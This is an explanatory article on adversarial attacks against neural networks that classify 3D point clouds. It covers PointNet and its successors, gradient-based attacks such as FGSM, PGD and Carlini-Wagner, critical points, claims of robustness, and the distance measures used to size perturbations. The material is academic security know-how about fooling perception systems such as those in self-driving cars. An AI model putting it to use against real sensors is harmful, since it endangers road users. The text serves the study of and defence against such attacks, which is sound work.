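# Adversarial changes to point clouds that fool 3D neural networks

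## What a point cloud is and how a network reads it

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space, each with coordinates (x, y, z) and sometimes further values such as colour or the strength of a reflected laser pulse. Laser scanners and depth cameras produce point clouds directly, and self-driving cars, robots and drones use them to detect what is nearby. The software that interprets a point cloud is usually a neural network, which takes in the coordinates and returns a label for the whole object, a label for each point, or boxes around the cars and pedestrians in a scene.

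An attacker can make such a network fail. In 2013, researchers found that small, carefully computed changes to a photograph could make a network name the wrong object. Xiang, Qi and Li applied this idea to point clouds in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018). They moved the points of a bottle slightly, or added points close to it, until the network assigned the bottle to a class they had chosen beforehand. Others soon found that deleting points could also fool a network.

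### An object from a design file, a street from a scanner

Much of the research on these attacks uses point clouds made from computer-aided design (CAD) models, which are digital drawings of solid objects, rather than from scans. ModelNet40 is a collection of 12,311 CAD models in 40 classes such as chair, bottle, airplane and toilet. Each model describes an object's surface as a mesh of flat faces. In *PointNet*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) turned each mesh into a point cloud by sampling 1,024 points from its faces, with more points on larger faces, and then scaling the result to fit inside a ball of radius 1. They trained their network on 9,843 of the models and tested it on the other 2,468.

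Xiang and colleagues followed the same procedure, as did many later researchers. Because of the scaling, distances in this literature have no physical unit. A shift of 0.05 is a twentieth of the ball's radius, whether the object is a cup or an airliner.

A street scan looks quite different. A lidar (short for "light detection and ranging") sends out laser pulses in many directions and measures how far each one travels before it is reflected. Each distance and direction give a point. A lidar on the roof of a car records the road, walls, parked vehicles and people in one cloud, measured in metres, but it captures only the sides that face it. The points also thin out with distance. *Lang3DSeg* (2026), a paper on labelling lidar scans, states that density falls with the square of the range, so a car twice as far away gets about a quarter of the points. A nearby van may have thousands of points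 and a distant cyclist only a handful.

Three other datasets are common in the field. ScanObjectNN contains about 15,000 samples in 15 classes, taken from indoor depth-camera scans of some 3,000 real objects, according to *A Survey on Deep Learning Architectures for Point Cloud Classification and Segmentation* (Kamal, Kumar and Prabhakaran, 2026). Real scans contain noise, missing parts and stray background, and they are harder to classify. In the survey's comparison, PointNet classifies 89.2% of ModelNet40 correctly but only 68.2% of ScanObjectNN. KITTI, from 2012, contains driving scenes with lidar scans, which researchers use mainly to test the detection of cars, pedestrians and cyclists. SemanticKITTI adds a class label, such as road, car or vegetation, to individual points in KITTI scans.

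### PointNet, step by step

A computer stores a cloud of n points as a table with n rows and three columns. The rows can be in any order without changing the object they describe, whereas shuffling the pixels of a photograph destroys the picture. An ordinary network's output, however, depends on the order of the rows. When Qi and colleagues fed the table directly into such a network, it classified 24.2% of the ModelNet40 test objects correctly. Sorting the points first raised the figure to 45.0%, which is still poor, partly because no sorting rule keeps nearby points together in the list when they move a little.

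PointNet, the network they proposed instead, takes the order out of the computation in three steps.

1. A small network processes every point separately, with the same weights each time. It turns the three coordinates of a point into 1,024 numbers, one for each of 1,024 channels. (That this equals the usual number of points is a coincidence.) A channel works roughly like a detector for some region of space: its value is high for points in that region and low elsewhere.
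2. In each channel, PointNet keeps the largest value that any point produced and discards the rest. The result is a single vector of 1,024 numbers, the global feature, however many points went in.
3. A classifier, which is another ordinary network, turns the global feature into one score per class. The highest score decides the label.

As a formula,

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = γ( max { h(x₁), …, h(xₙ) } ),

where h is the small per-point network, the maximum runs separately in each channel, and γ is the classifier.

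Suppose a cloud has three points and h computes two channels, giving point A the values (0.2, 0.9), point B (0.7, 0.1) and point C (0.5, 0.4). The global feature is the maximum in each channel, (0.7, 0.9), with the first entry from B and the second from A. Deleting C would not change the global feature, because C supplies neither maximum. But moving C to a place where its first value is 0.8 would change the global feature to (0.8, 0.9), which would change the classifier's input. Qi and colleagues call the points that supply the maxima, here A and B, the critical points.

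Any function that ignores order could replace the maximum, but on ModelNet40 the average reached 83.8% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for the maximum. The full PointNet also contains two small alignment networks. One computes a 3 × 3 matrix from the whole cloud and multiplies every point by it to bring objects into a similar pose. The other does the same for 64 intermediate features. Together they raise accuracy to 89.2%. They also give an attacker a second way to fool the network, because moving one point can change the matrix and therefore the positions of all the other points.

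Segmentation, the task of labelling each point, requires information about both where a point is and what it belongs to. PointNet therefore appends the 1,024 numbers of the global feature to each point's 64 intermediate features and passes the combined row through another shared network, which outputs a score for each class. Because every point's label depends on the global feature, altering a few points can, at least in principle, change the labels of unaltered points.

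### What later networks changed

PointNet handles each point alone until the single maximum at the end, so it has no direct view of local shape such as an edge or a curve. Its successors mostly try to fix this. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) chooses well-spread centre points, gathers the points in a ball around each, runs a small PointNet on every group and repeats the process at larger scales. *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduces DGCNN, which links each point to its nearest neighbours and computes features from the differences between them. It redraws the links at every layer, and in the deeper layers "nearest" means similar in features, so a link can connect the two wingtips of an aeroplane. Point transformers use attention, which computes how much weight each point should give to each of its neighbours. *Point Transformer*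 (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) uses 16 neighbours per point and, for classification, takes an average at the end where PointNet takes the maximum. *Mamba3D* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a state-space model, which processes a sequence item by item while keeping a running summary. Its computation grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, while that of full attention grows with the square. The drawback is that the model needs the points in some order, and a point cloud has none. To reduce the dependence on this arbitrary order, Mamba3D adds a second pass over the feature channels instead of one over the points in reverse.

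These changes raised accuracy. Mamba3D reaches 92.6% on ScanObjectNN without pre-training, about 24 percentage points above PointNet. Attack research has been slower to adopt the newer networks. *APC* (2026), a paper on defences, still tests on PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN because they are so widely used. Much of what researchers know about attacks on point clouds therefore comes from studying three networks from 2016 to 2018.

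Networks for driving scenes often do not read the points as a list at all. They first sort them into a grid, of which there are three common kinds:

- voxels, small boxes that divide up the space;
- pillars, which are vertical columns that span the full height of the scene;
- range images, which store a scan as a picture with one cell per beam direction and the measured distance in each cell.

Grids let engineers reuse the fast convolutions of image processing. *Feasibility of Indoor Frame-Wise Lidar Semantic Segmentation* (2026) sorts current lidar networks into point-based, voxel-based and projection-based ones. In open-vocabulary segmentation, where a user can ask for any class by name, *Lang3DSeg* found that every earlier lidar system it surveyed used a grid. The choice matters for attacks because, if a network records only whether a voxel is occupied, moving a point within its voxel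 has no effect, while moving it slightly farther, across a boundary, may have a large one.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The alteration has to be limited, because if an attacker replaced all the points of a chair with those of a table, the network would be right to answer "table". Attackers usually limit how far the altered cloud may lie from the original, in the hope that a person would still see a chair. Most attacks on point clouds change only the geometry and leave values such as colour alone, as Naderi and Bajić (2023) note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*.

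Attacks differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its parameters, and can compute exactly how the output responds to each coordinate. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks cover the range in between, such as when the attacker knows the type of network but not its weights. Black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider could do to a real product, but nearly all the popular attacks in Naderi and Bajić's overview are white-box.

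Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on which wrong answer is chosen. Turning a motorcycle into a bicycle, for example, is probably easier than turning it into a bathtub. Some researchers target the wrong class to which the model already assigns the highest probability, and others pick one at random, so their results are not comparable. Xiang and colleagues ran only targeted attacks because they considered untargeted ones easier.

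### How an attacker computes the change

White-box attacks use gradients, as training does. During training, a loss function J measures how wrong the network's output is, and the gradient of J shows how to adjust each weight to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead. For a cloud of 1,024 points, this gradient has 3,072 entries, one per coordinate, and each shows whether a small increase in that coordinate would raise or lower the loss.

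The simplest attack takes one step uphill:

P′ = P + ε · sign( ∇J(f(P), y) ).

Here P is the original cloud, y its correct label, P′ the altered cloud and ε the step size. The sign function keeps only whether each gradient entry is positive or negative, so every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. A point that moves in all three coordinates travels √3 · ε, or about 0.035 if ε is 0.02. This is called the fast gradient sign method.

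One big step is crude, because the gradient describes the loss only in the immediate surroundings of P. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and computes the gradient again after each one. Whenever a step carries the cloud further from the original than some fixed limit, the method moves it back to within the limit, and this is the "projection". What it tries to solve is

maximise J(f(P′), y) subject to D(P, P′) ≤ ε,

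where D is some measure of the distance between the two clouds and ε is now the total allowance. For a targeted attack the sign flips: the attacker descends on the loss for the desired wrong label. Despite its name, then, the untargeted form climbs.

The approach named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who devised it for images, does not set the size of the change in advance. It looks for the smallest change that produces the wrong label. In the form that Xiang and colleagues use, the attacker minimises

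g(P′) + λ · D(P, P′).

The term g measures how far the attack is from success. It is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the target class t, or zero once t is ahead. If "bottle" has the highest score at 7 and the target "vase" scores 4, g is 3. Once "vase" is ahead, only the distance term is left, which pulls the points back towards their original positions. Some versions require t to win by a margin, so that the result is not right on the boundary between two classes.

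The weight λ balances fooling the network against keeping the changes small. If λ is too large, the points hardly move and the attack fails, but if it is too small, the attack succeeds with changes that are easy to see. Xiang and colleagues look for a good value with ten rounds of binary search and keep the smallest successful change they find. This is slower than taking a single gradient step, but the changes tend to be smaller.

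Neither formula specifies D or whether the points of P′ are moved points or added ones. Much of the difference between attacks on point clouds comes from these two choices.

The standard score for these methods is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs for which the model gives the output the attacker wants. Xiang and colleagues took 25 test objects from each of the ten largest classes in ModelNet40 and tried to get each object misclassified as each of the other nine classes, for 2,250 attacks. A 100% success rate in this targeted setting means that all 2,250 attacks produced the intended class. This is a stricter test than an untargeted attack, where any of the 39 wrong labels would count as a success.

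Papers on defences often report the accuracy that remains under attack, and the attack success rate this implies depends on which errors are counted. In *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (2025), a baseline without the proposed defence classifies 70.99% of ModelNet40 objects correctly, and 63.82% under projected gradient descent. The attack's success rate is about 36% if every wrong answer counts as a success, but about 10% if only objects that were classified correctly before the attack are considered. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing how large a change the attacker was allowed to make.

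### Editing the file and changing the scene

Everything above describes a digital attack, in which the attacker overwrites the numbers in the point cloud directly. To do this, the attacker needs access to the data somewhere between the sensor and the network, for instance in a stored file or on a compromised computer. Only the bound on D limits where the attacker can place a point, so a point can hang in empty air or sit behind a solid wall.

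An attacker without such access has to work through the sensor, for example by placing an object in the street, altering a surface, or sending light into the lidar so that it registers something that is not there. The sensor then produces the coordinates, limited by its own geometry and the scene. An altered cloud that a real sensor could record in this way is physically realizable. A digital attack that fools the network may not meet this condition, and the early work left open whether its attacks did. Xiang and colleagues added points near an object's surface with a success rate of 100%, but they remark in a footnote that how to do this in the real world "is still a question".

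Point clouds in ModelNet40, a standard test dataset, have points on every side of the object because they are sampled from the whole mesh. A lidar in one position records only the near side, so no single scan could produce such a cloud, even before an attack changes it.

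## Why unordered points behave differently from pixels

Researchers developed the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack for images. An image is a fixed grid of brightness values, and an attacker changes only the values. A point cloud has no grid, so an attacker can make more kinds of changes, but the gradient gives less complete information about them.

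### Order, number, position and density

PointNet gives the same output for every order of a cloud's points, so an attacker gains nothing by shuffling them. But because the points have no fixed order, the seventh row of an altered cloud may not correspond to the seventh row of the original, and subtracting the two clouds row by row may give a meaningless distance.

PointNet++ is not strictly invariant to point order. It picks its centre points by farthest point sampling, which starts from one point and repeatedly adds whichever point lies farthest from those already chosen. The chosen centres therefore depend on the starting point, but the effect on accuracy is small. When Qi and colleagues varied the starting point at random, accuracy on ModelNet40 had a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points.

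The number of points can vary too. A 28 × 28 image always has 784 pixels, but an attacker can add 50 points to a cloud or delete 50, and PointNet still accepts the result. Exact copies of a point have no effect, because PointNet's max pooling gives the same result however many times a value occurs. Qi and colleagues relied on this when they turned images of handwritten digits into flat clouds of 256 points and padded the smaller clouds with copies of an existing point.

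An attacker can alter an image by changing the brightness of its pixels without moving them. A bare point has only a position, so any change to it changes the object's geometry, and there is no equivalent of adding a faint tint to a picture. Coordinates also lack the fixed range that limits brightness. Liu, Yu and Su (2019) point out in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* that an attacker can move a point by any amount, but that large moves leave stray points a person would notice.

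An attacker can add new points anywhere, which Xiang and colleagues describe as a difficulty as much as a freedom. The attacker can use the gradient to move an existing point, but not to find where in empty space a new point would do the most damage, so they have to choose its starting position some other way.

Finally, pixels are always evenly spaced, but points can be dense in one place and sparse in another, and this can affect a network's output. Liu and colleagues tested this with an iterative gradient attack that moved points only along the object's surface. After each move, they projected the point back onto the mesh triangle it was sampled from, so the shape stayed the same and only the spacing changed. The attack fooled PointNet on 26.0% of the ModelNet40 objects it had classified correctly, and PointNet++ on 24.5%. When they restricted the test to 16 classes that are easy to tell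 apart, both figures fell below 5%, so spacing alone seems to matter mostly for objects that resemble another class.

### Critical points and one-way changes

PointNet's maximum determines which of these changes have any effect. Entry j of the global feature is

u_j = max over i of h_j(x_i),

where h_j(x_i) is the value of point x_i in channel j, and the critical points are those that supply at least one of these maxima. The gradient follows directly. If x_i supplies the maximum in channel j, a small movement of x_i changes u_j exactly as it changes h_j(x_i). If some other point supplies it, a small movement of x_i does not change u_j at all.

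In a new cloud of three points and two channels, A has the values (0.9, 0.1), B has (0.2, 0.8) and C has (0.5, 0.5). The table shows how several changes affect the global feature.

| Change | Global feature |
|---|---|
| None | (0.9, 0.8) |
| Move C slightly | (0.9, 0.8) |
| Delete C | (0.9, 0.8) |
| Delete A | (0.5, 0.8) |
| Delete B | (0.9, 0.5) |
| Add a point with values (0.6, 0.6) | (0.9, 0.8) |
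| Add a point with values (0.3, 0.95) | (0.9, 0.95) |

C has zero gradient in both channels, so a gradient attack would not move it. But C is inactive only while A and B are in place. Once A is gone, C supplies the maximum in the first channel and becomes critical.

The table also illustrates that deleting points can only lower entries of the global feature or leave them unchanged, because the maximum over fewer points cannot be larger. Adding points can only raise entries or leave them unchanged. Shifting a point amounts to deleting it in one place and adding it in another, so it can raise or lower entries. The final scores are not limited in the same way, because the classifier may respond to a lower entry by raising the score of any class. An attacker who deletes points can reach fewer global features than one who shifts them, but the classifier may still assign a wrong label to one of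 those features.

The one-way rule holds exactly only for the basic PointNet, without alignment networks. The full PointNet has two of these, each with a maximum of its own, and a point like C may supply a maximum there even if it supplies none in the main network. Deleting it would then change the alignment of the remaining points, which could raise some features.

Each channel needs only one point to supply its maximum, so 1,024 channels require at most 1,024 critical points. This bound allows every point to be critical in a cloud of 1,024 points. In practice, however, critical points have been observed to be sparse. They roughly trace the skeleton of the object in the pictures that Qi and colleagues produced.

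### Tolerance of random loss

The original PointNet paper contains a theorem about changes that have no effect. For a cloud S, let C_S be its critical points. Let N_S be the set of all positions in space whose values exceed the global feature of S in no channel. Then

f(T) = f(S) whenever C_S ⊆ T ⊆ N_S.

Any cloud T that contains all the critical points and has no point outside N_S produces exactly the same output as S. The critical points keep every maximum at least as high as before, and no point in N_S exceeds any of the old maxima, so the maxima don't change. In the example above, N_S consists of every position where the first value is at most 0.9 and the second at most 0.8, so an attacker could add a million points there without changing the output.

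Qi and colleagues used this result to explain why PointNet handles damaged input well. In their supplementary tests, PointNet's accuracy without alignment fell only from 87.1% to 83.3% when a random half of the points was missing. Accuracy was 74.0% with three quarters missing and 33.2% with only 64 of the 1,024 points left. VoxNet, an earlier network that takes a 32 × 32 × 32 voxel grid as input, dropped from 86.3% to 46.0% when half the points were missing.

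These figures are poor evidence of how the network would perform against an attacker. The theorem guarantees nothing for a cloud that has lost even one critical point, and an attacker has no reason to keep them. It does not fully explain the random tests either, since deleting half of all points at random also deletes about half of the critical ones. The network probably tolerates random deletion largely because the points are redundant. A point on a surface usually has neighbours with similar values, so when it is deleted, one of them supplies a slightly lower maximum. These small losses are scattered over hundreds of channels and seldom push the classifier in one consistent direction.

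There are roughly 10¹⁴¹ ways to delete 100 points from a cloud of 1,024. A random test tries a few of them and measures the typical outcome, but an attacker needs to find only one that leads to a wrong label. In the three-point cloud, a random deletion is harmless one time in three, when it removes C, but an attacker who knows the network will never pick C.

The same gap between random and adversarial changes appears when points move. In PointNet's ordinary training, Qi and colleagues shift every point at random, with a standard deviation of 0.02. In *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) used projected gradient descent to shift points by at most 0.01 per coordinate, half that standard deviation, and PointNet's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 7.1%.

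### What neighbourhoods change

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018) note in *DUP-Net* that the theorem applies only to networks built like PointNet, which process each point separately and then take a single maximum over the results. Most later networks compare each point with its neighbours, so the simple account fails for them in several ways.

PointNet++ also takes a maximum, but within each ball of neighbouring points. If a point supplies no maximum in any ball it belongs to, its gradient is again zero. If the centres of the balls stay the same, deleting a point can only lower the first-level features or leave them unchanged. But the next level feeds those features into another small network, which may turn a lower input into a higher output. Deleting a point can also lead farthest point sampling to choose different centres. Because PointNet++ measures positions relative to the centre of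 each ball, moving a centre changes the relative position of every point around it.

In DGCNN the rule can fail at the first layer, where each maximum is taken over a fixed number of neighbours. If an attacker deletes one neighbour, the next-nearest point takes its place, and its feature value may be higher than all the others. Wang and colleagues describe PointNet as the special case in which a point's feature does not depend on its neighbours, which makes critical points easy to define.

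Transformers use attention, which has no sharp division between points that affect the output and points that do not. In the attention pooling that Sun and colleagues tested, each point's weight is an exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials of all points. The weight is never exactly zero, so every point generally receives some gradient, though it may be tiny. Point Transformer applies weights of this kind within each group of neighbours. Deleting a neighbour lets another point into the group and redistributes the weights, which can increase or decrease a feature's value.

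All these networks have to decide which points count as neighbours, and no gradient flows through that decision. For example, the first level of PointNet++ can use balls of radius 0.2. If a point 0.199 from the centre moves outwards by 0.002, it leaves the ball and stops contributing to it. The gradient does not capture this, because it describes only how the contribution changes while the point stays inside. Membership is a step function, whose derivative is zero everywhere except at the edge, where it does not exist. Nearest-neighbour lists, farthest point sampling and voxel occupancy have the same property.

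This makes the gradient less accurate but still usable. An attacker can compute the groups, hold them fixed while computing the gradient, take a small step and then recompute them. Sun and colleagues treated a filter that deletes outlying points in the same way, and their attack got past it. On ModelNet40, the iterative attack that Liu and colleagues ran succeeded slightly more often against PointNet++ (96.4% of objects) than against PointNet (90.1%).

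Grouping did seem to help against another attack by Liu and colleagues, which picks the most influential point, moves it by 0.5 in each coordinate and repeats this ten times. The attack succeeded on 56.4% of objects with PointNet but only 9.8% with PointNet++. The researchers suspect that points moved so far fall outside their balls and no longer matter much.

Even where the theorem does not apply, some points matter more than others, partly because of the cloud's shape. In *No-Box Attacks on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2022), Naderi, Dinesh and colleagues scored how much each point contributed to the decisions of PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN, then tried to predict the important points from the cloud alone, using 14 geometric measurements. These included a point's distance from the centre of the cloud and its distance from the average of its neighbours, which is large at edges and corners.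 The predictions were significantly better than random guesses, and they carried over to a fourth network, PointConv, which was not used to build the predictor.

### The claim that PointNet is inherently robust

Several early papers concluded that networks for point clouds resist attacks better than networks for images or voxels. *A Deeper Look at 3D Shape Classifiers* (Su, Gadelha and colleagues, 2018) found that imperceptible noise easily fooled voxel-based networks and networks that use rendered views of an object, while point-based networks were more robust to changes in point positions. Xiang and colleagues objected that the study's attack on PointNet was not effective, so the result may reflect a weak attack rather than a robust network.

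Xiang and colleagues nevertheless reached a similar conclusion from their own experiment. They took small greyscale images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and altered them with the fast gradient sign method so that LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits, would misread them. Then they converted each altered image to pure black and white, sampled 256 points from the digit and gave the flat cloud to a PointNet. As a control, they gave the black-and-white images to LeNet. The attack's strength, ε, is the amount by which it changes each pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

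| Accuracy at strength ε | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, grey images | 99.2% | 70.7% | 35.5% | 18.7% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| LeNet, black-and-white images | 98.9% | 97.2% | 93.3% | 86.2% | 75.4% | 28.0% |
| PointNet, sampled points | 99.0% | 98.6% | 98.1% | 96.8% | 94.1% | 63.8% |

At a strength of 0.4, PointNet classified 94.1% of the digits correctly, while LeNet classified only 12.0%. Xiang and colleagues took this as a sign that PointNet's structure is more robust than traditional convolutional networks, and attributed part of that robustness to max pooling.

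Most of the difference comes from converting the images to black and white, which alone brought LeNet back up to 75.4%. If the threshold lies halfway between black and white, as it did when Qi and colleagues prepared the same dataset, a change of 0.4 is too small to turn a white pixel black or a black pixel white. The conversion therefore erases most of the attack before the images reach any network. At a strength of 0.5, the changes reach such a threshold, which would explain why both black-and-white results fall so steeply there.

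The rest of the gap, between 75.4% and 94.1%, is also poor evidence of robustness. Xiang and colleagues computed every attack using LeNet's gradients, but PointNet has different weights, a different structure and a different kind of input. The experiment shows that attacks on LeNet transfer weakly to PointNet. To measure PointNet's robustness, they would have had to compute the changes on PointNet itself. They did this for 3D objects in the same paper, and the attacks that shifted points succeeded 100% of the time.

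Liu and colleagues argue that the maximum hides most points from an attacker who relies on gradients. Points that supply no maximum have zero gradient, so the attack does not move them. If a defender then deletes the points that the attack has displaced, the remaining points supply the maximums and still outline the true shape. For example, suppose the three-point cloud had a fourth point next to A, with the values (0.88, 0.1). An attack could drag A far away without moving this neighbour. Once a filter removes A as an outlier, the first entry of the global feature is 0.88, almost its original value. Liu and colleagues add that clean clouds have predictable spacing, which makes displaced points easier to spot, and that a cloud can lose some points without losing its shape. For these reasons they call point clouds and their networks "inherently more robust" than images and convolutional networks.

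The argument explains why a filter can work, but the effect it describes provides little protection without one. An attacker who moves only the visible points can still change the global feature, as the 90.1% success rate on PointNet shows. Hidden points can also become visible during an attack. If the attack pushes A's first value below its neighbour's, the neighbour supplies the maximum and has a gradient at the next step. An attacker who knows about the filter can plan for it, as Sun and colleagues did. Liu and colleagues did not test the comparison with images, since they ran no image networks, and it is not obvious how to match a shift of 0.05 in space with a change in brightness.

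Sparse gradients also hinder the defender. In adversarial training, the defender attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the altered objects correctly. Sun and colleagues argue that taking the maximum weakens this method because the gradient in each channel passes through only one of the 1,024 points. They trained PointNets this way with different methods of combining the points, then attacked each network directly, changing each coordinate by at most 0.05. The network that used the maximum kept an accuracy of 16.1%, compared with 25.1% for the sum. The median did worst, at 7.5%, even though outliers hardly affect it. It slowed down the attacks used in training, so the network learned from weak examples. The best result, 33.6%, came from their own design, DeepSym, which sorts the values in each channel and passes them all through a small trained network. Sorting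 makes the result independent of the order of the points, as the maximum does, but allows every point to contribute.

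## How the size of a change to a point cloud is measured

To measure a change to an image, researchers subtract each pixel's old brightness from its new one and combine the differences into a single number called a norm. The same method works for a point cloud if the attacker only moves points and records which new point came from which old one. If the attacker adds or removes points, some points have no partner to subtract. *AdvPC* (Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues, 2019) restricts its attack to moving points, so the norms remain exact. For other attacks, researchers need measures that compare two clouds without matching their points in advance.

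### Norms for moved points

Let δᵢ be the movement of point i, with components Δxᵢ, Δyᵢ and Δzᵢ, and let |δᵢ| be its straight-line length. Three norms are common:

- L2 = √( |δ₁|² + … + |δₙ|² ), which combines the movements of all the points;
- L∞ = the largest of |Δxᵢ|, |Δyᵢ| and |Δzᵢ| over all points, which is the biggest change to any one coordinate;
- L0 = the number of points that moved at all.

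L2 measures the total change, so it grows with the number of points. The shifting attack by Xiang and colleagues had an average L2 of 0.30 on clouds of 1,024 points. If every point moved the same distance, each would move 0.30/√1024, or about 0.009, which is less than 1% of the ball's radius. But *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) uses the L2 norm for the average size of the movements. Confusing the total with the average in a cloud of 1,024 points gives an error of a factor of about 32.

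An L∞ limit of ε, as Hamdi and colleagues define it, applies to each coordinate separately, so each point can move anywhere within a cube. *Topo-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the straight-line distance each point moves, so the point has to stay within a ball. The same ε allows larger movements under the L∞ limit.

*Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) compares attacks by the number of points they change. Two earlier ways of choosing points needed roughly ten times as many as its method and succeeded much less often. But a count does not measure how far the points moved, and if many barely moved, it needs a threshold for which ones to include. Xiang and colleagues start their added points as copies of existing ones and count only those that end up more than 0.01 from every original point. The count changes in whole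 steps and gives no useful gradient, so they report it but do not minimise it.

### Nearest-point distances

For clouds without matched points, researchers usually find the nearest original point for each altered point. Write d(p′, P) for the distance from an altered point p′ to the nearest point of the original cloud P. Then, for an altered cloud P′,

H(P′ → P) = the maximum of d(p′, P) over all p′ in P′,

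C(P′ → P) = the average of d(p′, P) over all p′ in P′.

H is the one-sided Hausdorff distance, and C is the one-sided Chamfer distance. The two-sided versions also measure from the original cloud P to the altered cloud P′. Two-sided Hausdorff is the larger of H(P′ → P) and H(P → P′), and two-sided Chamfer is usually the sum C(P′ → P) + C(P → P′).

Both distances depend heavily on the direction of measurement. If an attacker only deletes points, every remaining point is also in the original, so H(P′ → P) and C(P′ → P) are both zero, even if half the object is gone. If the attacker only adds points, the distances in the other direction are zero. Xiang and colleagues use only the P′ → P direction because their adding attack leaves the original points in place. Naderi and Bajić also describe the Hausdorff distance in that direction, but their formula measures from the original points to the altered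 ones. As written, it gives zero for every attack that only adds points.

Chamfer and Hausdorff distances can rank the same two changes in opposite order. For example, in version A of a 1,000-point cloud, one point moves 0.5 straight out from the surface and the others stay put. In version B, every point moves 0.02 along one axis and remains closest to its own old position. The distances below are measured from the altered cloud to the original.

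| Measure | A: one stray point | B: every point shifted slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Points changed (L0) | 1 | 1,000 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Hausdorff | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Chamfer | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| Chamfer with squared distances | 0.00025 | 0.0004 |

A is 25 times larger than B by Hausdorff distance, but B is 40 times larger than A by Chamfer distance. Squaring the distances before averaging gives A's stray point more weight and shrinks the Chamfer ratio from 40 to 1.6. If the stray point moved 0.8 instead of 0.5, A's squared Chamfer distance would be 0.00064, and squaring would reverse the Chamfer ranking, making A the larger change.

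Xiang and colleagues ran their adding attack once with each measure. The attack added an average of 88 points per object when they limited the Hausdorff distance and 51 when they limited the Chamfer distance, but the Chamfer version produced more obvious outliers. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2019) uses both measures together because a few outliers hardly raise the Chamfer distance.

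### Same name, different numbers

Papers define the Chamfer distance in several ways. The next table applies four published definitions to version B.

| Definition used by | Directions | Distances | Combined by | Result for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues; Hamdi and colleagues | One | Squared | Average | 0.0004 |
| Wen and colleagues | Two | Squared | Average | 0.0008 |
| Nampoothiry and colleagues | Two | Not squared | Average | 0.04 |
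| Naderi and Bajić | Two | Squared | Sum (average optional) | 0.8 |

For the same altered cloud, the largest result is 2,000 times the smallest. Hausdorff distances vary less, but Xiang et al., Hamdi et al. and Wen et al. all square them, so a value of 0.01 means that the farthest point is 0.1 away.

This makes it risky to copy numbers from one paper into another's table. Nampoothiry and colleagues report a Chamfer distance of 0.0024 for their own attack and 0.32 for CFG, the attack introduced in *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). This is an apparent improvement by a factor of 133. They also report an L2 of 0.22 and a Hausdorff distance of 0.36 for CFG. If 0.22 were the L2 norm of the change to the whole cloud, no point could have moved farther than 0.22, so the Hausdorff distance could not be 0.36. The L2 figure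 must be something else, perhaps an average per point, and it is doubtful that the 0.54 they report for their own attack is the same quantity.

### Density and curvature

Chamfer and Hausdorff distances can be close to zero even when a cloud changes a great deal, because they depend only on how far each point is from its nearest neighbour in the other cloud. Suppose 50 points lie close together at each end of a stick one unit long, and an attacker moves 40 points from the right end to the left. Ten points remain on the right, so every point in either cloud still has a close neighbour in the other.

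The earth mover's distance does register this. It pairs each new point with a different old point and takes the cheapest such pairing:

EMD(P, P′) = the minimum, over all one-to-one pairings, of the summed distances between partners.

In the example, 40 points must be paired with points at the other end of the stick, so the distance is about 40. The one-to-one pairing also requires both clouds to have the same number of points, so this version doesn't work for attacks that add or remove points.

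Other measures look at the shape of the surface. Wen and colleagues estimate the curvature around a point p from its k nearest neighbours q:

κ(p) = the average over q of | (q − p)/|q − p| · n |,

where n is the unit normal, a vector of length 1 at right angles to the surface. On a flat patch, the directions to all the neighbours are at right angles to n, so κ is 0. If the neighbours are 0.05 away and an attacker lifts the point 0.02 off the patch, κ rises to 0.37. If the attacker slides the point 0.02 within the patch, κ stays at 0. The full measure takes the squared difference between κ at each altered point and κ at the nearest original point, and averages these differences over the cloud.

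Nampoothiry and colleagues report a different curvature measure, the change in the standard deviation of curvature across the whole cloud. An attack could leave that figure unchanged by roughening one part of an object and smoothing another.

### Rotation

Rotating an object preserves the distances between its points, and a chair lying on its side is still a chair. But a rotation is a large change when measured point by point. Turning a cloud by an angle θ moves a point at distance r from the axis by 2r · sin(θ/2). In a ball of radius 1, the points farthest from the axis move 1.41 in a quarter turn and 0.20 in a turn of only 11.25°. Nearest-point distances are usually large too, except for objects such as a round bottle turned about its own axis.

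*On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used rotations to fool classifiers. Its black-box attack divides the possible angles about the three axes into blocks, tries a rotation from one block, and learns from each result which blocks fool the network most often. With all angles allowed and at most ten tries per object, it fooled PointNet on 98.3% of ModelNet40 objects, PointNet++ on 95.7% and DGCNN on 97.3%. These networks had been trained on objects rotated about one axis only.

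Zhao and colleagues then restricted the angles and attacked PointNet with up to 100 tries. They also ran a white-box attack that first rotates the whole cloud and, if that fails, stretches or squashes it.

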